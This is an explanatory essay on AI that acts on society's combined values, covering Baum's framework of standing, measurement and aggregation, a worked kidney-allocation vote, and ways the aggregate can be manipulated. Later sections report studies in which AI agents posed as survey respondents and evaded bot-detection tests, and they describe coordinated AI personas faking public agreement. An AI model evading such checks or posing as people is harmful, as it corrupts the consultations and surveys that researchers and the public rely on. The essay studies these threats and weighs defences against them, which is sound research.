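# AI that follows society's combined values, and how those values can be manipulated

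## What it means for an AI to follow society's combined values

An AI system that makes decisions about people needs some standard for telling better decisions from worse ones. Its builders can write that standard themselves, or they can collect the values of many people, combine them, and have the system act on the result. Elections and markets work roughly this way. Voters express their values on a ballot, buyers express theirs with money, and the many inputs become one outcome. Economists, philosophers and political scientists use the term *social choice* both for reaching a group decision by combining individual preferences or values and for the theory of how to do it. The theory goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on voting in 1785, and took its modern form with Kenneth Arrow's work in 1951. The resulting single set of values is the group's *aggregate societal values*.

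*Designers* are the people and organisations with the authority to decide how a system collects and combines values. They can include the engineers, their employer, and sometimes outside parties such as governments or civil society groups. *Participants* are the people whose values the system collects. They can be people who vote or answer surveys, annotators paid to compare an AI's answers, or users who give feedback on a reply.

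Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, has done much of the work on what this proposal involves. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) gives three reasons why designers favour it. The first is fairness, since people should have a say in decisions that affect them and a few programmers should not impose their own ethics on everyone else. Second, some designers would rather not deal with ethics, and a social choice design lets them leave the question to the public. Third, others expect better results, because a large group has insights that a small team lacks and may balance out the oddities in any one person's views.

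The appeal to fairness is hard to reconcile with the appeal to better results. A designer who claims that crowds do better needs a standard of "better", and the crowd cannot supply one without judging its own results. The standard has to come from an ethical view that somebody chose beforehand, which the appeal to fairness was meant to rule out. Baum treats whether crowds do better as an empirical question and leaves it open. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that large segments of humanity may have base or evil preferences, in which case counting more people would make the result worse.

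### The main versions of the proposal

Wendell Wallach, of Yale's bioethics centre, and the philosopher Colin Allen use the term *bottom-up ethics* for machines that learn morality from experience. In top-down ethics, by contrast, programmers encode rules or a moral theory. The magazine Yale Scientific describes a case where direct programming is enough: the designers of a robot that looks after elderly people can foresee that a patient will refuse medicine, and can write the response in advance. Direct programming is harder for situations that nobody foresaw. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, suggest that the most practicable approach might be to imitate how children develop a moral sense, though they note that this process is not very reliable even in children. Wallach (2007) also considers evolving moral agents inside a computer, which raises the problem of how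 to specify the survival of the "most moral". A machine that learns its ethics from the people around it ends up with some blend of their views, which is why Baum counts bottom-up ethics as social choice.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's scheme for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to look past what people currently ask for. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that the AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled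 one of 60%. Yudkowsky's motive is fairness, since he sees programmers as ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he adds that the machine should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them ultimately from human behaviour. The uncertainty is meant for safety. As Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explains his thinking, a machine that is unsure what people want has to keep looking to them for guidance. These three principles alone don't specify whose preferences count or how to weigh one person's against another's.

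The version already in everyday use is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (*RLHF*). People compare outputs from a model and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to build a *reward model*, a scoring function that predicts which outputs people would favour, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. Many people's comparisons go into one reward model, so the method combines their values even if nobody involved thinks of it as a vote.

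The term *value alignment* is broader, covering some of this work and much else. A system aligned to one owner is a limiting case of social choice, in which only one person counts. A system aligned to an ethical theory that its designers chose in advance is not an example of social choice, unless the theory requires consulting the public. A system that pursues what is good for people regardless of what they value is not an example either, since people do not always value what is good for them.

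### Three decisions that come first

Baum's central objection is that society's combined values, which all these versions treat as already existing, do not exist until somebody has made three decisions. *Standing* is the decision about whose values to include. *Measurement* is the decision about how to find out what each of them values, for instance by surveys, votes, observed behaviour or extrapolation. *Aggregation* is the decision about how to combine the individual values into one result. Different decisions produce different combined values, and Baum sees no neutral set of decisions.

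Baum's main example is a self-driving car that has to choose between driving fast and saving energy. The choice matters across a whole fleet. He cites Mersky and Samaras, who found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% with the way the car was programmed. If the car learns how to drive from its occupants, only they have standing, although everybody else lives with the pollution. Designers could extend standing to the neighbours, to animals, or to future generations, who will live with the climate. Each extension would change how the car drives.

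One occupant might be an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from recordings of her driving would go fast, while one that learned from a questionnaire about how she thinks she ought to drive would save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and each has some claim to reveal what she really values. Her case is not unusual. Baum cites a review by Frederick and colleagues of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The discount rates in those studies, meaning the rate at which a gain loses importance with each year of delay, ranged from −6%, where people value later gains more than present ones, to infinity, where the future counts for nothing. Some of the spread arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from the researchers' procedures.

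For aggregation there is a real and rather embarrassing case. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. Every interaction counted, so the people who came back again and again had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. Baum calls this the "vote early and often" principle. One vote per person might have produced a better-behaved Tay, but equal votes have a familiar defect of their own, which is that a majority can override a minority's interests every time. (Microsoft does not seem to have had bottom-up ethics in mind. Tay picked up its principles from the public all the same.)

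Baum argues that designers cannot escape these decisions by asking the public to make them, because any poll or vote already depends on them. A poll on who should have standing needs a list of people to poll, and a vote on the voting rule needs a voting rule. When women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote, men voted to give it to them, since only men could vote. Telling the AI to work out society's combined values does not help either, because the three decisions define what those values are. Somebody has to impose some values to set up a legitimate process for finding out everybody's values, which Baum, borrowing a term from Mahendra Prasad, calls the "democratic imposition problem".

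Yudkowsky anticipated this problem in 2004, writing that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He proposes that the programmers write a provisional procedure, good enough only to ask what procedure humanity would want. The answer then replaces the original, possibly with something quite different. This is a serious reply because it gives humanity a way out of the designers' mistakes, which a fixed list of principles does not. But it does not remove the designers' influence. Yudkowsky allows that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each satisfactory by its own standards, or might all converge on much the same one. The designers' first choice hardly matters if the procedures converge, but it may determine the outcome if they don't. Nobody has ever run such a procedure, so we don't know whether they would converge.

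Baum concludes that designers cannot avoid thinking about ethics by adopting social choice, because deciding whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them raises major ethical questions. This weakens the fairness argument for social choice, which can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views. He also suggests that the choice between social choice and a fixed ethical theory may matter less than people suppose. Even with a utilitarian AI, which maximises total welfare, someone must decide whether future generations count.

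That last step is open to dispute. A designer who gives every adult one vote decides less than one who writes the policy himself, and "at most reduces" could still describe a very large reduction. The size of the reduction depends on how much the three decisions can change the outcome while the participants and their opinions stay the same. A small invented example shows that they can change it completely.

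### One set of ballots, three winners

Suppose a health service wants an AI to allocate donated kidneys, and wants the public to choose the policy. There are three candidates:

- Policy A gives each kidney to the patient who has waited longest.
- Policy B gives it to the patient who would gain the most years of life.
- Policy C gives it to the sickest patient.

One hundred people rank the policies from best to worst. Everyone agrees that these people's views should count and that a ranking fairly measures what they think. Their ballots fall into five groups.

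| Ranking, best to worst | Number of people |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 18 |
| A, C, B | 16 |
| B, C, A | 33 |
| C, A, B | 15 |
| C, B, A | 18 |

The simplest rule counts only first choices, as many national elections do. Policy A gets 18 + 16 = 34 votes, policy B gets 33, and policy C gets 15 + 18 = 33, so **A wins** by one vote.

Another rule compares the policies two at a time by majority vote. A policy that beats every other policy is the *pairwise-majority winner*, also known as the Condorcet winner.

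- B against A: 33 + 18 = 51 people rank B higher, and 18 + 16 + 15 = 49 rank A higher.
- B against C: 18 + 33 = 51 people rank B higher, and 16 + 15 + 18 = 49 rank C higher.
- C against A: 33 + 15 + 18 = 66 people rank C higher, and 18 + 16 = 34 rank A higher.

B wins because it beats both of its rivals. There isn't always such a winner. Condorcet found that if three people rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Every option therefore loses to another.

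The *Borda count* uses the whole ranking. Each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. With three policies, a first place earns two points, a second place one, and a last place none.

- A: 34 first places and 15 second places give 2 × 34 + 15 = 83 points.
- B: 33 first places and 18 + 18 = 36 second places give 2 × 33 + 36 = 102 points.
- C: 33 first places and 16 + 33 = 49 second places give 2 × 33 + 49 = 115 points.

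**C wins**, comfortably.

The three rules produce different winners from the same ballots because each uses different information from them. The question of which policy "society" prefers has no answer until someone picks a rule, and there is a reasonable argument for each. More people rank A first than any other policy, a majority prefers B in each head-to-head comparison, and C has the highest average ranking. Under common conditions, standard RLHF ranks options as the Borda count does, which is the rule that favors C here.

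### How people can steer the result

A health official who privately wants policy B can easily get it without altering any ballots. She can announce that the service will go by head-to-head majorities and give the respectable argument for doing so. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that where several options are ethically defensible, designers can work out which one delivers the outcome they like and adopt it for that reason. An honest designer might have chosen the same rule, so the rule by itself gives no evidence of the motive.

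Baum defines *manipulation* broadly, as any action that changes the combined result in the direction the actor wants. Unlike in ordinary speech, the word does not imply disapproval here, and whether a given manipulation is wrong is a separate judgement. Ethics teachers who change their students' minds are manipulating the combined result, and Baum admits that his own paper may do the same. People can also manipulate the result without having AI in mind. Baum argues that the genocide of Indigenous peoples left their values underrepresented, so any AI that follows the values of people now alive may inherit that bias.

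Other writers use "manipulation" more narrowly. Moral philosophers usually mean that one person changes another's values by deception, social pressure or emotional appeals. Social choice theorists usually mean *strategic reporting*, which is stating values other than one's own to get a better result. An example is tactical voting, in which a voter whose favourite has no chance votes for the more tolerable of two candidates tied for the lead. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by strategic reporting, and work by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite in the 1970s showed that voting rules cannot be strategyproof under common conditions. Baum thinks it unfortunate that theorists have focused so heavily on this form of manipulation.

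Baum defines manipulation widely enough to cover both genocide and a philosophy seminar, so knowing that somebody manipulated an aggregate does not settle whether to object. The wide definition does let him list what might go wrong without first deciding where persuasion ends and coercion begins, a line that philosophers have trouble drawing. He leaves out the use of AI to influence people for other ends, such as targeted advertising, because nobody there is trying to change the values that an AI system acts on.

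Baum sorts the cases by which of the three decisions they involve and by whether they occur in *design* or *implementation*. Design covers how designers build standing, measurement and aggregation into the system. Implementation covers what happens when the finished system collects people's values. The table gives his example for each combination.

| | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
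| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | No example |

The design column covers cases where somebody rigs the rules of the process. The health official could have polled only patients who had been on the waiting list for years, which would probably have favoured policy A. She could also have asked whether a dying patient should have to queue behind a healthier one, a loaded question that favours policy C. An AI system that sorts people into groups before combining the groups would be open to a form of gerrymandering, the practice of drawing electoral districts so that one party gains. Governments have long known how to rig votes. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a short summary that shares the paper's title, shows a ballot from the 1938 referendum on Nazi Germany's annexation of Austria,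 with a larger circle for "yes" than for "no". Baum is concerned that a rigged AI process, like a sham election, could give its owners an unearned claim to legitimacy.

Manipulation during implementation leaves the AI's rules unchanged and changes the population. In Baum's most extreme example, an AI is built to follow the values of everyone currently alive, and someone who wants it to adopt a particular ethical view kills everyone who holds a different one. The AI then measures the values that remain, finds only the killer's view, and acts on it. It has followed its own rules, and its design may even have rewarded the killing. Forced assimilation instead changes what the AI measures. The victims survive and keep their standing, but after enough "re-education" they give different answers.

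The count can still be manipulated once the system is running. The bottom right corner of the table is empty because Baum treats any interference with how the system combines values as a change to its design, even when an outsider breaks in and alters the tally long after launch. He acknowledges that the line between the columns is blurred in other places too. For example, lawmakers who make voting easier for one part of the population are changing the design, but the change takes effect through who turns up to vote.

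Outsiders can also manipulate the system by deceiving or pressuring its authorised designers into changing it, which security specialists call social engineering. Or they can feed it adversarial input, which is data altered so that a machine-learning program misreads it. Such input could make an AI misidentify who has standing or wrongly infer what they value.

In 2024 Baum judged that few AI social choice systems were in use, mainly for research. Since they had little effect on the world, he saw little need to guard them yet. He recommended watching the technology and having ideas ready in case such systems came to matter more. However, he doesn't list RLHF among the forms of AI social choice, and by 2024 companies had already used it to train popular chatbots. Those companies mostly wanted answers that people would find helpful, and few would have described the annotators as representing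 society. But their training still combined many people's judgements into one scoring function, and someone had decided whose judgements to collect, what to ask them, and how to combine the replies.

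## Deciding whose values count, and keeping the count honest

Political philosophers have long argued about who should get a say in a decision, and Baum takes two principles from their work. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone the decision affects has standing. Under the *all-subjected principle*, only people who must obey it do. In the kidney example, the all-subjected principle would count the patients on the waiting list and perhaps the surgeons who must follow the policy. The all-affected principle would add their families, possible donors, and anyone who might need a kidney one day, which is nearly everybody.

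The all-affected principle follows from the fairness argument for social choice, but who is affected depends on the options under discussion. If somebody proposes a fourth policy of buying kidneys abroad, people in other countries gain a stake, and the electorate grows before anyone has voted. The all-subjected principle defines the electorate more clearly, and Baum notes that women's suffrage follows it, since women had to obey laws they had no part in making. But it leaves out people across the border who breathe a country's smoke. It is also awkward to apply to AI, because a chatbot's users don't have to obey it the way citizens must obey a state's laws.

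Both principles, taken literally, give standing to children. Baum points out that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and elections exclude them because they supposedly lack the judgement to vote. Leaving them out could tilt an AI's values on questions where the young differ from the old, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people, though he thinks it may not matter much as long as their parents count. It is harder to decide whether to include violent and antisocial people. A designer might well want to keep them from teaching a car how to drive, but would then have to define who they are, and past definitions of madness now look wrong.

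Counting only people now alive is practical, since nobody else can answer questions about their values. But living people tend to care less about the future than about the present, so an AI that follows their values will too. The main reason to count future people is that they could vastly outnumber us, as the Earth should stay habitable for billions of years. But somebody has to represent them, and if each future person counts as much as a living one, whoever does so will have nearly all the influence over the AI.

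Baum's case for counting animals' values starts with farm robots, which already manage livestock in some places. A robot that learned only from farm managers could treat the animals worse than human farmhands do, because it would lack whatever sympathy the farmhands have. One that also learned from the livestock might find gentler methods, or might conclude that it should set the animals free. But nobody knows what it is like to be a cow, so the builders would have to guess what the animals' behaviour means, and what the robot learned would depend heavily on those guesses.

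On whether AI systems themselves should count, Baum cites the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard, who would grant legal standing to a machine with complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits. The argument is that a society that denies standing to beings as deserving as its own members undercuts its reasons for treating those members as equals. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid the problem by never building such machines. He also identified the main difficulty with giving them a vote, which is that anyone with enough hardware can copy them.

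### Who has standing in practice

Companies that train chatbots have mostly decided whose values count by choosing whom to hire. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI had screened applicants partly by how well their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers. This is ordinary quality control for a company that wants consistent labels, but it is also uncomfortably close to the first entry in Baum's table, giving standing only to allies. The paper acknowledges that the group did not represent everyone whom the model would affect.

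*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) was an attempt to do better. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers recorded who each participant was, so that others could see whose preferences they were using. But the researchers recruited only English-speaking crowdworkers through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. People without English or an internet connection had no standing, whatever their country. Where a company learns from its users' ratings instead, only the users who submit ratings have standing, and Tay gave standing to the users who made the most effort.

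### Changing who is there to count

Disputes over voting eligibility in existing democracies suggest how AI designers might behave. Baum mentions voter identification, voting rights for convicted felons, and statehood for the District of Columbia. American parties have taken the positions that suit them on these issues, as they did earlier on statehood for Alaska and Hawaii. An AI company could likewise serve its own interests by deciding that only "experienced users" should shape its model.

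People who cannot change who is eligible to take part can still keep eligible people away. Baum's examples include the Ku Klux Klan's violence against Black voters, advertising that discourages a rival's supporters, employers who refuse time off on election day, and campaigners who tell people the wrong date. A public consultation on an AI's values would have similar weaknesses, since a hostile campaign could persuade one community that taking part is pointless or dangerous.

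Baum also extends his example of killing rivals to war between states. Suppose one country spends its money on AI and a rival spends its on weapons. If the first builds a very powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, the second can take control of the AI by killing the first country's population. Baum thinks the ban on murder and the scale of killing required would normally rule this out, but he worries that a desperate government might think control of a superintelligence was worth the killing. A government could also misjudge the consequences, as states did when they planned for nuclear war for decades before anyone knew about nuclear winter.

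A partial fix is to freeze the list of people on a certain date and keep counting the values of anyone who dies afterwards. This would remove the reward for killing if the AI's makers had already recorded those values, but it would also exclude everyone born later.

Freezing the list of people whose values count does not correct for earlier killings. Indigenous peoples were once the only inhabitants of the Americas and are now a small minority there. Baum argues that without genocide they would make up a much larger part of the world's population, and perhaps a large majority in the Americas. Imported diseases complicate the estimate, because they might have killed many people even if the settlers had meant no harm. He adds that Indigenous peoples tend to place more value than others on nonhuman life and on future generations. If so, an AI that counts everyone now alive equally will give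 less weight to both than it would have if the genocide had not happened. Baum says that designers who make no allowance for this in effect accept that "might makes right".

The argument's claim about population is hard to dispute, even though nobody can give the number. Its claim about values is less certain. Baum supports it with Indigenous scholarship on AI, which is evidence of what some Indigenous thinkers believe but doesn't establish what a much larger population would believe today after five centuries of a different history. The direction of the bias seems plausible to me only to the extent that those values would have lasted.

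Governments can also influence who will be counted in future. Baum cites Israel's fertility policy, which aims partly at keeping a Jewish majority, and the many countries that have sterilised members of particular groups by force. Such policies take a generation to change a population, but if AI systems had standing, their owner could produce a majority within moments by installing the same program on more machines. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue similarly in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that one vote per mind is hard to combine with unlimited copying, so a society that admitted such minds would have to restrict one or the other. An attacker who found a way to alter one copy's values could also alter all the others', and Baum suggests that this might be reason enough to deny such systems standing. Yet refusing them a vote merely because they would win has an ugly precedent,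 which Baum finds in apartheid South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the Black majority.

### Participants who do not exist

It is cheaper to invent people than to kill or breed them. Suppose that someone slips seven fake ballots into the kidney vote, where policy C won the Borda count, and that each ranks the policies B, A, C. Each fake gives B two points, A one and C none:

- A: 83 + 7 = 90 points.
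- B: 102 + 14 = 116 points.
- C: 115 + 0 = 115 points.

B now wins by one point, although no real participant has changed her mind and only 6.5% of the ballots are fake. The other rules are no safer. Two extra first choices for B would let B beat A under first-choice voting, and three fake ballots ranking C, B, A would make C the pairwise-majority winner.

The best-documented fraud of this sort took place in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. One supposed supporter of repeal had been dead for seven years. An industry group,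 Broadband for America, had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fakes, or about 50 cents each, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). One college student who opposed repeal submitted another 7.7 million, as Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC’s Net Neutrality* (2021) notes.

The industry group had hired marketing firms to find real supporters by offering prizes such as gift cards. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that the Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew the firms were making people up. So a sponsor can end up with fake supporters without asking for them. Three of the firms had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns, and Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18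 Million Fake Comments on FCC* reports that this work produced about a million comments and over 3.5 million signatures. The fake comments on the two sides nearly cancelled out, but they still far outnumbered those from the roughly four million genuine commenters. An AI that had learned the public's values from the whole file would have learned mainly from comments faked by a few marketing firms and a student.

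Investigators needed access to internal emails, bank records and invoices to establish all this. Even so, the security blog Schneier on Security (2021) argued that the scheme came to light because it was relatively crude, and that AI could produce convincing comments in the same quantities.

Fake responses can also distort a result when nobody is trying to steer it. In 2022 a health-planning agency in New York State ran an online survey that paid a small reward. Within days it noticed a surprising number of Deaf respondents, though it had not yet begun its outreach to Deaf people. Hundreds of respondents also claimed to be both veterans and Amish or Mennonite, a combination that advisers from those communities thought very unlikely. Farash, Sienkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable spam detection and prevention in a community-engaged public health survey*, report that after eight months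 of work the agency judged only 3,861 of its 20,451 records, or 19%, to be authentic. In one county the average age was 32 among fake respondents and 50 among real ones. In another, one postal area with 1% of the population supplied 43% of the sample. The raw data would have badly misled anyone using it to plan services for older people. Some of the fakes also claimed to belong to groups that surveys usually miss and that the agency was trying to reach.

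Language models can make this worse. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that took on an invented person's age, income, education and politics and answered a whole survey in character. He gave it 20 standard questions for catching bots and careless people, 300 times each, and it made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts. Adding one instruction could change its opinions without changing its stated identity. When he told it to favour the Republicans, the share of its invented people who backed the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38% to 97%, while their reported party membership stayed about the same.

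Westwood also calculated how many fake respondents it would take to change the result of a close election poll. He used seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate appeared to lead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new lead outside the margin of error. These numbers are small in large part because the race was close, and a 20-point lead would be much harder to overturn. But an AI's designers are most likely to consult the public on questions that divide it, so close results may be common.

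Westwood did not put his respondent into a real survey panel. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that passing one questionnaire is much easier than staying in a managed panel. The better panels follow each member over time, check devices, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. The criticism is sound but limited, and one co-author works for Prolific while another used to advise it. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply.

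Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) have since supplied some of the missing evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. To learn how often humans fail tests meant to detect AI, they tried 12 such tests on 211 people who took a survey in person. They kept the five tests that humans rarely failed and AI agents often failed, and ran the same survey on seven online platforms. The table gives the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five.

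| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch's MTurk panel | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person, which supports Rothschild and colleagues' view of the better panels. The MTurk figure supports Westwood's warning about the worse ones. Failing a test does not prove that an AI answered, since a person at home can paste text or look things up. Still, the suspect responses changed a result. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to fill in surveys, the MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, against 0.86 for the people tested in person. Without the suspect responses, the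 MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build AI agents that could beat the tests. Six agents whose designers had not seen the survey failed every time. One whose designer knew all five tests was never caught, though he left out the browser check to avoid breaking its terms of use. That agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, and human participants received $1, so the researchers reasonably conclude that nobody could make a living from it. But someone who wants a particular outcome doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, seven fake kidney ballots would cost about $44, and the 52 fake respondents in Westwood's hardest case about $324, plus the cost of getting accounts. The survey cheats whom researchers catch today mostly want the fee and have no reason to agree on an answer, so a small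 group with a shared aim would do far more damage per person.

Schroeder and colleagues (2026) describe such a group in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They forecast that coordinated AI personas, each with a lasting identity and a memory, will be able to create a false appearance of public agreement. An agent would need a lasting identity to get past the account checks that Rothschild and colleagues rely on.

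### What the defences cost

The New York health agency tried most of the low-cost defences. reCAPTCHA, a common automated test for bots, made little difference, and the survey still took in more than 1,000 new records a day. A question about local knowledge failed too, because the fake respondents found a plausible answer and kept reusing it. Ending payments to people who answered online did help, as did blocking connections from abroad. Staff and volunteers with tablets also collected records at churches, barber shops and community events. These made up about half of the records the agency finally kept, and gave it a trusted sample for judging the rest.

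Each of these measures can exclude real people. People on low incomes may be the first to drop out when the payment stops. A common filter removes responses that share an internet address, and Farash and colleagues warn that it also removes families and people who use a library's connection. Some of Zhang and colleagues' best evidence came from typing patterns, including unusually few keystrokes. That pattern would presumably count against someone who dictates her answers because she cannot type. A filter that wrongly removes only 2% of real people can distort the count if most of them belong to the same small group.

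Checking identity documents makes it harder for one person to hold many accounts. It also excludes people without documents and gives the organisers a record linking names to opinions on subjects such as abortion or religion. Some people will refuse to take part because of this, and others will be careful about what they say. An identity check also doesn't establish who writes the answers. Prolific advertises ID-checked participants, but *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study there copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying doesn't prove that someone used AI, and a person who borrows a chatbot's words may still mean them. Accounts can also change hands after the check. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes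 Facebook posts by people buying and selling MTurk worker identities, and quotes a researcher who found that many apparent bots were people abroad trying to earn money.

An invitation-only panel keeps out volunteers with an agenda, but it gives the organisers control over who gets in, which a dishonest organiser could abuse. Random selection is better in this respect because neither the organisers nor an outsider can choose who is picked. Westwood thinks that samples drawn from random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune to his artificial respondents. But these samples cost more and miss people with no fixed address, and many of those selected will decline. The organisers also still decide which list the names are drawn from, so a lottery held only among long-waiting kidney patients would be as skewed as a poll of them.

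## Asking people what they value

Once designers know which participants are real, they have to find out what each of them values. Baum thinks people don't have one consistent set of values, and points out that even moral philosophers keep finding that no theory can satisfy all of their intuitions at once. Any method therefore picks up one version of a person's values, as happened with the environmentalist who drives fast, and another method may pick up a different version.

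### What each method picks up

Asking people directly, in a survey or on a ballot, is cheap and records the views they are willing to state. *Social Choice for Moral AI*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, reproduces an item from a psychological questionnaire. A woman throws a stapler at a colleague who is snoring during her talk, and respondents rate how wrong this is on a five-point scale. Respondents know what they are judging, but designers can learn little from their answers about other situations.

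General questions can hide disagreement, because people understand the same value differently. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a factory that pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. One person defends the factory for the good of the community, and another opposes it for the same reason. A survey about abstract values would count them as agreeing. Whoever writes the questions decides how general they are, how they are worded, and which answers people can choose from.

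Designers can instead show people pairs of concrete cases and infer from their choices how much weight they give each feature. Conitzer describes a scheme by Noothigattu and colleagues in which each voter compares a few dozen pairs and a program learns a model of that voter's preferences. When the AI meets a new dilemma, it uses a summary of these models to predict the voters' preferences, and a voting rule turns those predictions into a decision. This method can detect trade-offs that people make but might struggle to explain. However, it finds weights only for the features that the designers put into the cases, and participants have no direct way to say that a feature should not count.

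Conitzer and his colleagues tried case comparisons on kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Online workers chose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. The researchers turned these choices into scores and used the scores to break ties in the matching algorithm. This mostly affected the pairs that are hardest to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O. A few features in a questionnaire could therefore affect who gets a kidney, even though the scores only broke ties.

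Observing behaviour avoids the problem that people don't always do what they say. But people with different values often behave alike, and people compromise. In another of Tzeng and Dignum's examples, a manager tells an employee who values honesty to withhold information from a client during a negotiation. A system that learned only from her conduct that week would infer that she cares little about honesty. Baum notes that spending is also a poor guide to how much people care, because the rich may pay a lot for something that hardly matters to them. When a system learns values from behaviour, the discretion lies with whoever holds the records and decides which behaviour to treat as evidence.

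Participants can also discuss a question before they vote on it. Their votes then reflect more considered views, and they may learn about consequences they had overlooked. Baum doubts that discussion reliably improves people's values, because groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. Discussion also lets the organisers choose the briefing papers, the experts and the chair, and a slanted briefing could change people's values before anyone measures them.

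Extrapolation relies least on anything people have said or done. Its supporters hope that the contradictions in people's present preferences would disappear if people could think everything through. Yudkowsky imagines people doing this together, because he expects company to make them nicer. Baum offers the philosopher David Benatar as a counterexample. Benatar reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out, and Baum thinks this careful thought made his values worse. A supporter of extrapolation could fairly reply that Baum is assuming common sense is right and Benatar is wrong, when reflection was supposed to settle that kind of question.

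But relying on imagined reflection gives designers more discretion than any other method. They have to decide how long the reflection lasts, whether people do it alone or together, and what to do with any contradictions that remain. Participants can't easily check the result either. If a woman rejects the values that the system attributes to her, the designers can answer that she hasn't reflected enough.

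Baum compares choosing a method for its likely results to a "nudge", as when a state increases the number of organ donors by making donation the default. Designers could let each participant choose how the system measures her values, but they would still influence the outcome through the method they set for people who make no choice.

### Rankings and strength of preference

Designers must also decide whether to record only the order of people's preferences or their strength as well. In the kidney vote, 18 people ranked the policies A, B, C. Some may think B is almost as good as A and others that it is almost as bad as C, but their ballots are identical. Yudkowsky's scheme counts strength. Doing so can also settle some of Condorcet's cycles. Baum suggests that if two of the three people slightly prefer B to C and the third strongly prefers C, then C might be the best choice.

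To take into account how strongly people feel, designers have to compare one person's feelings with another's, and nobody has a common unit for them. Two people who feel the same about the stapler may describe it differently, one as "very wrong" and the other as "somewhat wrong". Some people also hold *protected values*, which they refuse to trade for anything else. Baum imagines one person who wants an absolute ban on heavy pollution and another who thinks nobody should ever lose the right to drive as they like. An AI that tried to measure these opposing views might find that both are infinitely strong. It could cap the strength of each view, but that would misstate what both people believe.

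Conitzer asks people for exchange rates between harms. Participants fill in the number that makes this sentence true: producing one bag of landfill rubbish is as bad as using *x* gallons of petrol. If three people answer 2, 4 and 10, the average is 5.3 and the median, or middle answer, is 4. An advantage of the median is that the third person could answer 1,000 without changing it. These rates show how each person weighs one harm against another, but not how much they care about either harm compared with other people.

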